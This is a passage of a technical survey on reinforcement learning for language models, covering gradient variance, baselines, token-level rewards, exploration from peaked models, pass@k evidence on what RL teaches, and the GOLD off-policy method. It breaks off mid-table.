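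Length is only a rough guide to noise, however. Li and colleagues found that responses of the same length differed widely in the size of their summed score terms, and that longer responses to the same problem tended to have smaller sums. A likely reason is that a token adds very little when the model gives it a probability near 1. A token's average contribution, measured at the logits, is $1 - \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, where $\pi(v)$ is the probability of each possible token. This is 0.5 when the probability is split evenly between two tokens and about 0.02 when one token has a probability of 0.99. A long routine calculation can therefore add less noise than a short passage in which the model spreads its probability over several tokens at each step.

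### Subtracting a baseline

The cheapest remedy is the baseline. If the reward is independent of the size of the summed score terms $S = \sum_t s_t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(r-b)\,S\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2]\;\mathbb{E}\,\|S\|^2 = \big(\sigma^2 + (\mu-b)^2\big)\,Tv$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward. With no baseline, the reward factor is $0.05^2 + 0.34^2 = 0.118$. With $b = 0.34$ it is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, which is 47 times smaller. The baseline leaves the expected gradient alone, so the whole reduction is a reduction in variance. In the "sat" or "lay" example, it cuts the number of samples from about 4,700 to 100.

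The independence assumption concerns only the size of $S$. If the reward were also independent of its direction, the expected gradient would be zero. Even independence of size may fail, for instance if unusual wording tends to score badly. Li and colleagues give the classic formula for the best constant baseline in the general case, which is an average reward weighted by size:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,r\,\|S\|^2\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,\|S\|^2\,]}$$

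Half of a hypothetical model's summaries use predictable wording, with a reward of 0.40 and $\|S\|^2 = 10$, and half use unusual wording, with a reward of 0.28 and $\|S\|^2 = 30$. The mean reward is 0.34, but the best baseline is 0.31. The second moment of the estimate is 1.98 without a baseline, 0.072 with the mean and 0.054 with the best baseline. Subtracting the mean gives nearly all the reduction in this example.

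The baseline also has to suit the input. If an article is easy to summarise and its rewards average 0.50, a running average of 0.34 over all articles leaves a factor of 0.028, about 11 times the minimum. Sampling several outputs for each input solves this. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, do this with RLOO, whose leave-one-out estimate from $k$ rollouts is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(r(y^{(i)}) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r(y^{(j)})\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^{(i)} \mid x)$$

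Leaving a rollout's own reward out of its baseline keeps the baseline independent of that rollout. Suppose four summaries score 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.40. The other three average 0.32, so the best summary gets a weight of 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08. Subtracting the average of all four would give it 0.06. With $k$ rollouts, using the full average multiplies every weight by $(k-1)/k$. An average of three rewards is noisy, which raises the variance factor from 0.0025 to 0.0033, but averaging the four gradients then cuts the variance to about a quarter. This requires generating four times as much text.

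A learned value function, usually a second neural network, avoids the extra rollouts by predicting the final reward from the text so far. If the prediction rises from 0.33 to 0.35 when the model adds a word, that word can receive credit of 0.02, even if the rest of the summary turns out badly. But the credit is wrong whenever the predictions are wrong. PPO implementations usually blend predicted and actual rewards through a parameter $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the credit comes from changes in the prediction, which are less noisy but may be biased. At $\lambda = 1$, the credit is the actual reward minus the prediction for the preceding text. The value function also takes memory, and PPO may already have to store the model in training, a fixed copy of it and a reward model.

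### Rewards for individual tokens

A more direct remedy is to score parts of the output separately. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, using xCOMET, a neural metric that marks the errors in a translation and rates each as minor, major or critical. They applied SFT to a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model, then ran PPO with either one xCOMET score per sentence or a reward for each token.

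| Direction | Metric | SFT | Sentence-level reward | Token-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | COMET | 87.2 | 87.1 | 88.3 |
| | chrF | 67.4 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| German to English | COMET | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| | chrF | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| English to French | COMET | 86.0 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
| | chrF | 67.6 | 67.6 | 60.1 |
| French to English | COMET | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| | chrF | 67.7 | 67.7 | 61.2 |

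Token-level rewards raised COMET in every translation direction, while sentence-level rewards barely changed it. But chrF, a version of chrF++ that counts only characters, fell by about 7 points in both French directions. This drop is hard to explain because BLEU, which uses the same references, rose in those directions.

The gain also depended on the score assigned to each kind of error. A standard scheme gives 0 to a correct word, −1 to a minor error, −5 to a major one and −25 to a critical one. With those values, the English–French model scored no better on COMET than SFT. The gains came from using 8, 4, 2 and 1 instead. The token-level models were therefore trained toward a somewhat different objective from the sentence-level ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lower variance.

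Two professional translators rated 200 English–German translations from 0 to 100. One gave token-level RL an average of 66.9 and sentence-level RL 66.8. The other gave token-level RL 56.1 and sentence-level RL 57.6. Both rated SFT at least about 2 points below either kind of RL.

In the same experiments, Ramos and colleagues also trained with BLEU, given either as one score at the end or as the change in BLEU after each token. The changes add up to the final BLEU, so the two goals are nearly the same. But with per-token changes, a token no longer receives credit for points earned before it, which should reduce gradient variance. The token-level version still scored slightly lower on BLEU in all four translation directions, for example 42.9 against 43.3 from English to German.

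Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) had already found, in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, that token-level rewards worked less well than one reward for the whole text minus a baseline. They trained GPT-2 to repeat itself less, with a reward equal to the share of four-token sequences in the output that were not duplicates. They tried two token-level rewards, based on whether the current sequence was new or would come up again later, both with and without a value function. They also tried PPO, which made perplexity unstable and did not give comparable results. The paper describes these failures briefly and gives no numbers for them. It also used greedy decoding instead of sampling to generate outputs, so its update was not a true REINFORCE estimate.

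RL researchers call this problem credit assignment, and by mid-2026 there was a large literature on it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 69 papers. In principle, one can measure a token's credit by generating many continuations with that token and many with alternatives in its place, then comparing the average rewards. Zhang proves that this comparison is unbiased if both branches restart from exactly the same state. But it takes far too much computation to do for every token, and it shows no difference between tokens if no continuation earns a reward, as Prakash and Buvanesh found on their graph task.

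Gradients of a reward model provide a cheaper approximation. In Wu, Tan and colleagues' *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), a token's influence is the change in reward from replacing it with a padding token. One backward pass through the reward model estimates this for all tokens at once:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R^{\top} (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ in the reward model, and $e_\varnothing$ is the vector for padding. The method then gives the more influential tokens in each reasoning step a larger share of that step's reward. Adding this to GRPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven maths benchmarks from 48.0% to 53.8%. Plain GRPO used only the correctness of the final answer, while the new method also used a model that scores each step, so some of the gain probably comes from those scores.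 The method also ignores whether a token raised or lowered the reward. Using that information made the results worse, which would be surprising if the estimates measured credit.

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, because its method and GRPO use the same reward model and the same number of rollouts. The method uses the reward model's gradient to estimate whether making each sampled token more or less likely would raise the reward, then gives more weight to the updates that should help most. The weights average 1, so the response keeps its overall GRPO advantage. The method beat GRPO on all four evaluation metrics with 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Since the weights depend on the sampled tokens, the update no longer follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. Better credit assignment can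 evidently help, but this method requires a differentiable reward model, so it can't use ROUGE or BLEU as the reward.

### How much information a reward carries

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman argues that supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while a policy gradient provides a roughly constant amount per rollout. The REINFORCE update is the sum of the score terms multiplied by the advantage (the reward minus the baseline). The model samples text from its own probabilities, so only the advantage contains new information about what the reward favours. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, it carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits, which is one bit for a right-or-wrong reward.

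In the running example, the model gives "the cat sat on the mat" a probability of 0.0008, so seeing the reference provides $-\log_2 0.0008$, or 10.3 bits. Marking a sampled sentence right or wrong provides one bit if the pass rate is 0.5, but only 0.011 bits if it is 0.001. The gap widens as sequences get longer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that RL on long reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, versus about 3 bits per token late in pre-training.

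Schulman tested one consequence of the argument with LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters. Training on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 rollouts each can supply at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough to store that information. Training this LoRA with RL worked as well as training all the model's parameters. This result fits the bound, although a small update could also suffice for other reasons.

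The one-bit limit applies to right-or-wrong rewards, and overlap metrics are more informative. If a reference has 50 word pairs, ROUGE-2 can take 51 values, so a score could carry up to 5.7 bits, still much less than a 51-word reference provides. Token-level rewards raise the limit further, and Thinking Machines notes that other kinds of RL might learn much more from each rollout.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that all bits are equally useful. Some of the 10.3 bits in the reference concern the choice of "sat" over "lay", which may not matter to a reader, whereas every bit of a reward concerns the quantity that RL maximizes. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this to explain why RL often improves strong models within tens or hundreds of steps. It also points out that SFT on a model's own successful outputs does worse than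 RL, despite having a target for every token. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the only new information in those outputs is which ones succeeded, and RL has that too.

Practical speed-ups are also much smaller than the bit counts suggest. According to *SRPO* (2026), feedback on every token requires 10 to 100 times fewer gradient steps than RL with a single final reward, even though it provides more bits by a factor of the output's length, which can be many thousands. The bit-count argument is most convincing when a model has a lot to learn, as T5 did on NarrativeQA. A supervised checkpoint may need only a few well-chosen bits to improve, so the argument doesn't explain why RL often adds so little after SFT.

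### Variance when the model starts out strong

Ahmadian and colleagues think researchers worry too much about gradient variance when training language models with reinforcement learning. Much of the evidence that REINFORCE is too noisy for text came from models with random or weak starting parameters. After pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which keeps the gradients of the log-probabilities small. Using a value function to reduce variance further may therefore not be worth the bias it introduces.

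They tested this by varying $\lambda$ in PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained for dialogue. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, which has the most variance and the least bias, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. They then compared PPO with simpler methods, using GPT-4 to judge how often each model's output beat a reference response. All runs started from supervised checkpoints.

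| Win rate (%) | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a value function, $\lambda = 1$ | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 rollouts | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 rollouts | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

These results are better evidence against biased estimates than against reducing variance. RLOO with four rollouts beat REINFORCE by 6 to 9 points, and it mainly differs by using more samples and a better baseline, both of which reduce variance with little or no added bias. PPO may also have had other problems, since its responses in the Llama dialogue runs averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues used a learned model of human preferences as the reward and did not try ROUGE or BLEU.

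The conclusion doesn't carry over well to long outputs. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. GRPO and RLOO improved the model for hundreds of steps, until the gradient suddenly grew and accuracy collapsed. They then gave each token position its own baseline, an average of the group's rewards that puts more weight on responses with larger score terms up to that point. Training stayed stable, and the best score on AIME 2025 was 30.3%, against 25.3% for GRPO and 24.4% for RLOO. Four rollouts per problem worked about as well as 32, which cut the number of generated tokens by about two thirds.

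Variance may not be the only cause of the collapse. The software that samples text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities, which biases the gradient. Correcting this mismatch made GRPO more stable on ordinary maths problems, but it didn't fix the instability when the model could also run code over several turns. Summaries and translations of a few dozen tokens are much closer in length to the outputs in *Back to Basics* than to those in these maths and code tasks. Variance is therefore probably a smaller obstacle to raising ROUGE or BLEU than to training on long chains of reasoning, when training starts from a supervised checkpoint and uses several rollouts per input.

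## Exploration from an already confident model

After supervised fine-tuning, a model usually puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. This peakiness keeps the variance of gradient estimates fairly low, but it also limits exploration. RL learns from the model's own samples, so if the model ranks the best token low, that token will seldom be sampled and reinforced.

### Why the leading tokens gain first

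Suppose that after "the cat", a model gives "lay" a probability of 0.6 and "sat" 0.05, and spreads the other 0.35 over words that don't fit. "Sat" earns a reward of 2, "lay" earns 1 and the rest earn 0. On average, one sample in twenty will be "sat". If its probability were 0.001, twenty samples would have only a 2% chance of including it.

More sampling doesn't fully solve the problem. When the model's final layer turns logits into probabilities, the expected REINFORCE update to a token's logit is proportional to

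$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward, here 0.7. The logit of "lay" rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and that of "sat" at 0.05 × 1.3 = 0.065. "Lay" therefore pulls further ahead, although its reward is only half as large. Its logit stops rising only when the average reward reaches 1, and by then the model may hardly ever write "sat".

Maximum likelihood training on a reference containing "sat" would instead raise the logit of "sat" at a rate of 0.95 and lower that of "lay" at a rate of 0.6.

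### The argument of Choshen and colleagues

Choshen and colleagues used this effect to make a broader argument about translation. Supervised translation models are peaked, meaning they put most of their probability on a few tokens. RL usually draws between 1 and 20 samples per input and makes between 1 and 100 passes over the data, so it samples only a few different tokens at any point in a sentence. If rewards are never negative, it raises the probability of whatever it samples. The distribution should therefore become more peaked before it becomes better, and a good token with a low rank should take impractically long to reach the top. Their most contentious conclusion from this is that some of the gains researchers credit to the reward may come from the peakiness itself.

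A simulation tested the claim about low-ranked tokens using a single layer that chooses one token from a vocabulary of 30,715. For realistic starting points, it used 1,000 sets of logits from a trained Transformer translating a standard test set. The target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were initially most likely earned 1, and all others earned 0.

In 100,000 steps, the target became the most likely token only when it started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps, about as many as the researchers estimate for a real training run. The simulated conditions favored RL because the reward was noise-free and applied directly to the token, and the learning rate was 0.1, about 1,000 times the usual value for translation.

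In the actual translation system, the correct token already ranked first in about two thirds of contexts. In about half of the others it ranked fourth or lower, where the simulation predicts almost no progress. After training, the correct token ranked first more often and second less often, with little consistent change in the rest of the top ten, which fits this prediction.

An important limitation of the simulation is that each context has its own logits, so nothing the model learns in one context can help in another. A Transformer uses the same parameters in every context, so it may learn a word that is hard to discover in one sentence from a similar sentence where the word is easy to discover.

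### Training on a constant reward

To test whether the gains came from the reward, Choshen and colleagues trained their German–English system twice. In one run, the reward for each token was the average BLEU of 20 sampled ways to finish the sentence, and test BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. In the other run, the reward was 1 for every token, regardless of quality, and test BLEU rose to 30.72. The first run also made the model more peaked. Its average entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

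A constant reward changes the model even though the expected update is zero, because individual updates are not zero. Most of them favour the leading token. Suppose this token has a probability of 0.8. Its logit rises by 0.2 times the learning rate when the model samples it, and falls by 0.8 times the learning rate when the model samples any other token. The expected change is the learning rate times 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, which is 0.

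A real training run visits most contexts only a few times, so many of them get the small increases and never the large decrease. Even over a longer run, the increases and decreases need not cancel out, because the updates shrink as the leading token's probability approaches 1, and a distribution that gets close to certainty tends to stay there. In the simulation, a single step with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85.

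Subtracting a baseline equal to the constant reward would remove all these updates, because each would be multiplied by zero. When the researchers centred the real BLEU reward on zero by subtracting a constant, their translation system stopped improving. Centring normally helps REINFORCE, so they took this as another sign that the reward was not responsible for the gain.

Peakiness is still an incomplete explanation. If every distribution became sharper but no token changed rank, greedy decoding would produce the same translations as before, although beam search could produce different ones because it compares the probabilities of whole sentences. Greedy output can improve only if some tokens change rank, and a constant reward can cause this only by accident.

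### Minimum risk training

Many translation researchers use minimum risk training instead of REINFORCE. The name sometimes just means maximising expected reward, but more often it refers to a method that samples a set $S$ of outputs, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 within the set, and maximises the average reward under these new weights:

$$\tilde R(\theta, S) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, r(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y')^\alpha}$$

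Choshen and colleagues call this contrastive minimum risk training and prove by counterexample that it does not maximise expected reward. Their model has a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5, and three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5\theta - \theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. If we draw two outputs at a time with $\alpha = 1$ and average the gradient of $\tilde R$ over all possible pairs, the average is positive when $\theta$ is below about 0.295 and negative above it, so training settles at about 0.295 instead of 0.25.

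The proof is correct, but its practical weight is small. In this example the method ends with an expected reward of 0.5605, when the best possible is 0.5625. The choice of $\alpha$ also matters. With $\alpha = 1$, a likely output counts twice, because it turns up more often in the samples and also gets a larger weight when it does. Researchers often set $\alpha$ to about 0.005, at which an output 1,000 times as likely as another gets only 3.5% more weight. The gradient of $\tilde R$ can be written as

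$$\nabla \tilde R = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\Big(r(y) - \sum_{y' \in S} Q(y')\,r(y')\Big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)$$

When the weights are nearly equal and repeated outputs are kept in the sample, this is close to REINFORCE with the sample's average reward as its baseline. Its expected direction is then almost exactly right, and in the example above it would settle very close to 0.25. The Heidelberg University blog post similarly describes minimum risk training as averaging gradients over several samples.

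The method does not solve the exploration problem. In the one-layer simulation, with 20 samples per step, it also moved the target to first place when it started second, but struggled when it started third. However, it made the distribution less peaked than REINFORCE did, because tokens outside the sample don't lose probability to those in it.

### The reply from Kiegeland and Kreutzer

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that RL had done so little because the model had little left to learn. They compared two German–English Transformers, one already trained on IWSLT14, a small collection of translated talks, and the other on the much larger WMT15 collection. They then trained both with RL on IWSLT14, using BLEU as the reward. IWSLT14 was a new domain only for the second model.

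They also varied the RL method. In some runs they subtracted a running average of past rewards from each reward, and in others they rescaled the rewards in each batch to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Either change gives bad samples a negative weight. In other runs they changed the sampling temperature. The table shows BLEU with a beam of 5, averaged over three runs for each trained model, and how much the average probability of the most likely token rose in the new domain.

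| Training on IWSLT14 | BLEU, familiar domain | BLEU, new domain | Rise in top token's probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| Policy gradient, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | 21.58 | 79% |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| Policy gradient, rescaled rewards | 34.30 | 23.50 | 88% |
| Policy gradient, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | 23.82 | 95% |
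| Policy gradient, average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |
| SFT on the references | – | 29.38 | 25% |

In the familiar domain, no method gained more than 0.6 BLEU. A constant reward added only 0.01 here, though when gains are this small it could easily look as good as a real one. In the new domain, the reward mattered. Minimum risk training gained 6.7 BLEU, while a constant reward made the model worse. The constant-reward score equals the starting score, apparently because the best checkpoint was the one from before this training. A learning rate ten times smaller avoided the damage but added only about 0.1 BLEU.

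Peakiness also doesn't predict which method does best. The constant reward raised the top token's probability the most but did not improve translation quality, while SFT raised it the least and improved quality the most. The average probability of the reference tokens moved in the same direction as translation quality, rising by 0.126 with minimum risk training and falling by 0.123 with the constant reward.

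SFT had a large advantage because it trained on the reference translations themselves, while RL used only scores computed from them. Even so, minimum risk training achieved about three quarters of SFT's improvement, and policy gradient with an average baseline achieved a little under half. Minimum risk training scored five outputs per input and the policy gradient runs scored only one, so this comparison doesn't show that the minimum risk objective is better.

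The evidence on exploration is more mixed. In the familiar domain, a higher temperature moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks, and so did the baseline, which shows that low-ranked tokens can move up. But translations didn't improve. With a real reward, a temperature of 1.2 was the worst setting in both domains, and in the new domain it scored 2.2 BLEU lower than a temperature of 0.8. Higher temperatures didn't help Razin and colleagues on NarrativeQA either. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, negative updates helped much more than extra variety did.

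Part of RL's gain in the familiar domain also seems to come from producing outputs that the original model could already find with beam search. With greedy decoding, policy gradient with a baseline raised BLEU from 33.49 to 34.20. The original model scored 34.12 with a beam of 5, so beam search alone gave most of the same improvement.

The strong version of the peakiness claim, that the reward contributes little, doesn't hold outside the setting where it was found, but two other parts of the argument do. Token probabilities scale the updates, so RL is slow to promote improbable tokens. And a gain of half a point of BLEU is poor evidence that a model learned anything from the reward, unless the researchers also tried an uninformative reward for comparison.

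### Random rewards on maths problems

A similar dispute arose over RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, usually to a maths or coding problem. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward is unrelated to the answer, so its expected policy gradient is zero, as it is for a constant reward.

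PPO's clipping may be one reason for the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that if the limit is a 20% increase per batch, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. Clipping therefore limits probability increases for rare tokens but not for likely ones.

The likely tokens may have been correct because the model had seen the test problems during training. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems, and they either did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled, because another study found the clipping effect too small to matter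 and saw gains in other model families too. As in translation, though, a reward with no information helped only in some settings, so testing only one setting would have led to the wrong conclusion.

### Evidence that RL sharpens what the model already knows

Most of the recent debate is about whether RLVR finds solutions that the starting model rarely or never samples, or mainly makes its existing solutions more likely. Researchers usually test this with pass@$k$. If RL only shifts probability towards solutions the starting model can already produce, the starting model should match the RL-trained model when both get enough attempts.

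Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL models solved more maths, coding and visual reasoning problems than their base models with one attempt, but fewer with tens or hundreds. Longer training widened this gap. On held-out maths problems, GRPO raised the pass@1 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. After RL, a similar model solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, all among the 23 that the base model could solve.

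Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and for 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used correct reasoning. The RL model's more peaked output distribution is only part of the cause. When the researchers raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it improved slightly at large $k$ but still did worse than the base model. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat the base model at every $k$.

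Smaller studies have had similar results. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model after RL solved 29 school maths problems that it had previously got wrong with greedy decoding. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples.

The loss of variety seems to occur early in a solution, when the model chooses an approach. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found that RL changed token probabilities 11 to 16 times as much before the first arithmetic operation as after it. The model could still carry out approaches it had nearly abandoned, but it rarely started them; supplying just the opening raised the completion rate from 1.8% to 21.2%. A model trained with SFT kept more than twice as much coverage as the RL-trained model.

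However, the evidence for many published crossovers is weaker than it looks. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) retested nine public RL models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and that result didn't survive a correction for multiple tests. The limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossover, because base models tend to write longer answers and reach the limit more often. With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter RL models fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss.

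Yang traces the real crossovers to a small minority of problems. RL improved hard problems on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the RL model settled on a single wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. The base model solved two AIME problems at the same rate, 14 times in 128 attempts each. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. In controlled runs from one small base model, all four versions of GRPO fell behind it at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. SFT stayed ahead throughout.

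### Evidence that RL finds new answers

RL can make some problems newly solvable even when pass@256 falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model came to solve some of them during ordinary RL, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems it had previously solved. However, the original model might have solved some of the newly solved problems if given more attempts.

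They then trained only on problems where all 8 samples had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would make no update on these problems because it subtracts the average reward, but their method gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 and subtracts nothing. This resembles the constant-reward experiment with the sign reversed. Most updates now lower the probability of the model's most likely tokens, which may lead it to produce different answers. A refined version solved 19 of 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for GRPO, but lost a little single-attempt accuracy on most benchmarks.

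The clearest gains come from tasks other than standard maths. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts per problem, the RL model solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for its supervised starting point. It solved 33 problems that the supervised model didn't, and missed one that the supervised model solved. In *KARL* (2026), a search agent did better with two attempts after RL than with sixteen before it, though sixteen is too few to show that the solutions were new. Multi-step tasks don't always show such gains. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that base models gained more from repeated attempts on agentic tasks than post-trained models did, even after RL on a single domain.

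*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how RL can lead a model to new solutions it was never rewarded for. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. RL on easier problems might raise the success rate per step to 0.9, which would let the model solve the long problem 35% of the time. One could call this sharpening, because the model could already do each step, or discovery, because it almost never solved the whole problem before.

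### A test with a known starting probability

As *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out, nearly all of this evidence is observational, because nobody knows exactly what a large model learned before RL. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games of their own design. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, it is better to switch to the hammer. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed this switch, then trained the models further with GRPO.

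When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to make it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or less often, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL reduced its already low probability by a quarter to a half. But with four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, so RL can do more than sharpen the model's existing preferences.

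The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch, which the researchers could calculate before RL began. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. Additional successes in the same group added little, so spreading the same number of attempts over many small groups worked better. The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and these models, the largest of which had 85 million parameters.

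Choshen and colleagues gave each context its own logits, which left out how learning in one context affects behavior in others. These runs also show that this effect can be large. The puzzle had nine rules like the one about the key, and most runs learned to switch on all nine or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

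## Learning off-policy from demonstrations

On-policy RL methods such as REINFORCE train the model on its own samples, so they can only reinforce text that the model happens to produce. Off-policy methods train on text from a source other than the current model. Some of them apply policy gradients to human-written references, which this literature calls demonstrations and which are good texts even if the model would never have produced them. An early off-policy method for text is GOLD (generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations), which Pang and He proposed in 2020.

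### The argument against exploration

In many RL problems, the learner has to act to find out what happens next. In text generation, the result of each action is known in advance, because adding a token gives the old text plus that token. Exploration can therefore only discover good texts that differ from the reference. Recognising such texts requires a reward that is reliable on outputs no person has written, and Pang and He argue that text generation lacks one. For example, if the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the output "a cat was sitting on its mat" scores 0 on ROUGE-2, although it means nearly the same. They conclude that exploration has little benefit here, even though it requires the model to search an enormous space in which only texts close to the reference earn any reward.

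This argument is convincing for overlap metrics. ROUGE measures how closely an output resembles a reference that the developers already have, so the model may as well learn from the reference directly. The argument is much weaker for maths problems, where a program can confirm a correct answer that nobody wrote down in advance.

### Deriving GOLD

The on-policy gradient, written token by token, is

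$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \hat Q_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big]$$

where $\hat Q_t$ is the return, the sum of the rewards from token $t$ onwards. If the only reward is a score for the finished text, every token has the same return and this is REINFORCE.

GOLD has no samples from $p_\theta$, only texts from human writers, whose distribution we can call $q$. Importance weighting corrects for the difference. If a text is twice as probable under the model as under the writers, it counts twice. For the term at token $t$, the weight is a product of ratios:

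$$w_t = \prod_{i \le t} \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}{q(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}$$

Pang and He describe the resulting estimator as unbiased. That holds if the people who wrote the references could have produced any text the model might produce, and if $\hat Q_t$ is the return the model would earn by finishing the text itself. But GOLD computes the return from the rest of the human-written reference, so this step already introduces some bias.

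GOLD then keeps only the last ratio in the product, because training with the full product was sensitive to hyperparameters and slow to converge. The single ratio has less variance, but it ignores how unlikely the model was to write the preceding words. GOLD therefore trains on human prefixes, as MLE does, and gives up one of the two advantages that RL was supposed to have.

That leaves the denominator, which nobody knows. Pang and He treat all $N$ references in the training set as equally likely and every other text as impossible. The denominator is then a constant, and they drop it:

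$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_{\text{references}} \sum_t p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)\, \hat Q_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

Using a constant denominator changes how much each word counts. If a model matched human writers perfectly, all the true ratios would be 1, and a rare word in a reference would count as much as a common one. With the constant, the rare word would count for less even for this model.

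Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a reference probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.01, and every return is 1. The last two columns show the weight times $1 - p$, which is how strongly each method raises the logit of the reference token.

| Token's probability | MLE weight | Full product | GOLD weight | Logit update, MLE | Logit update, GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
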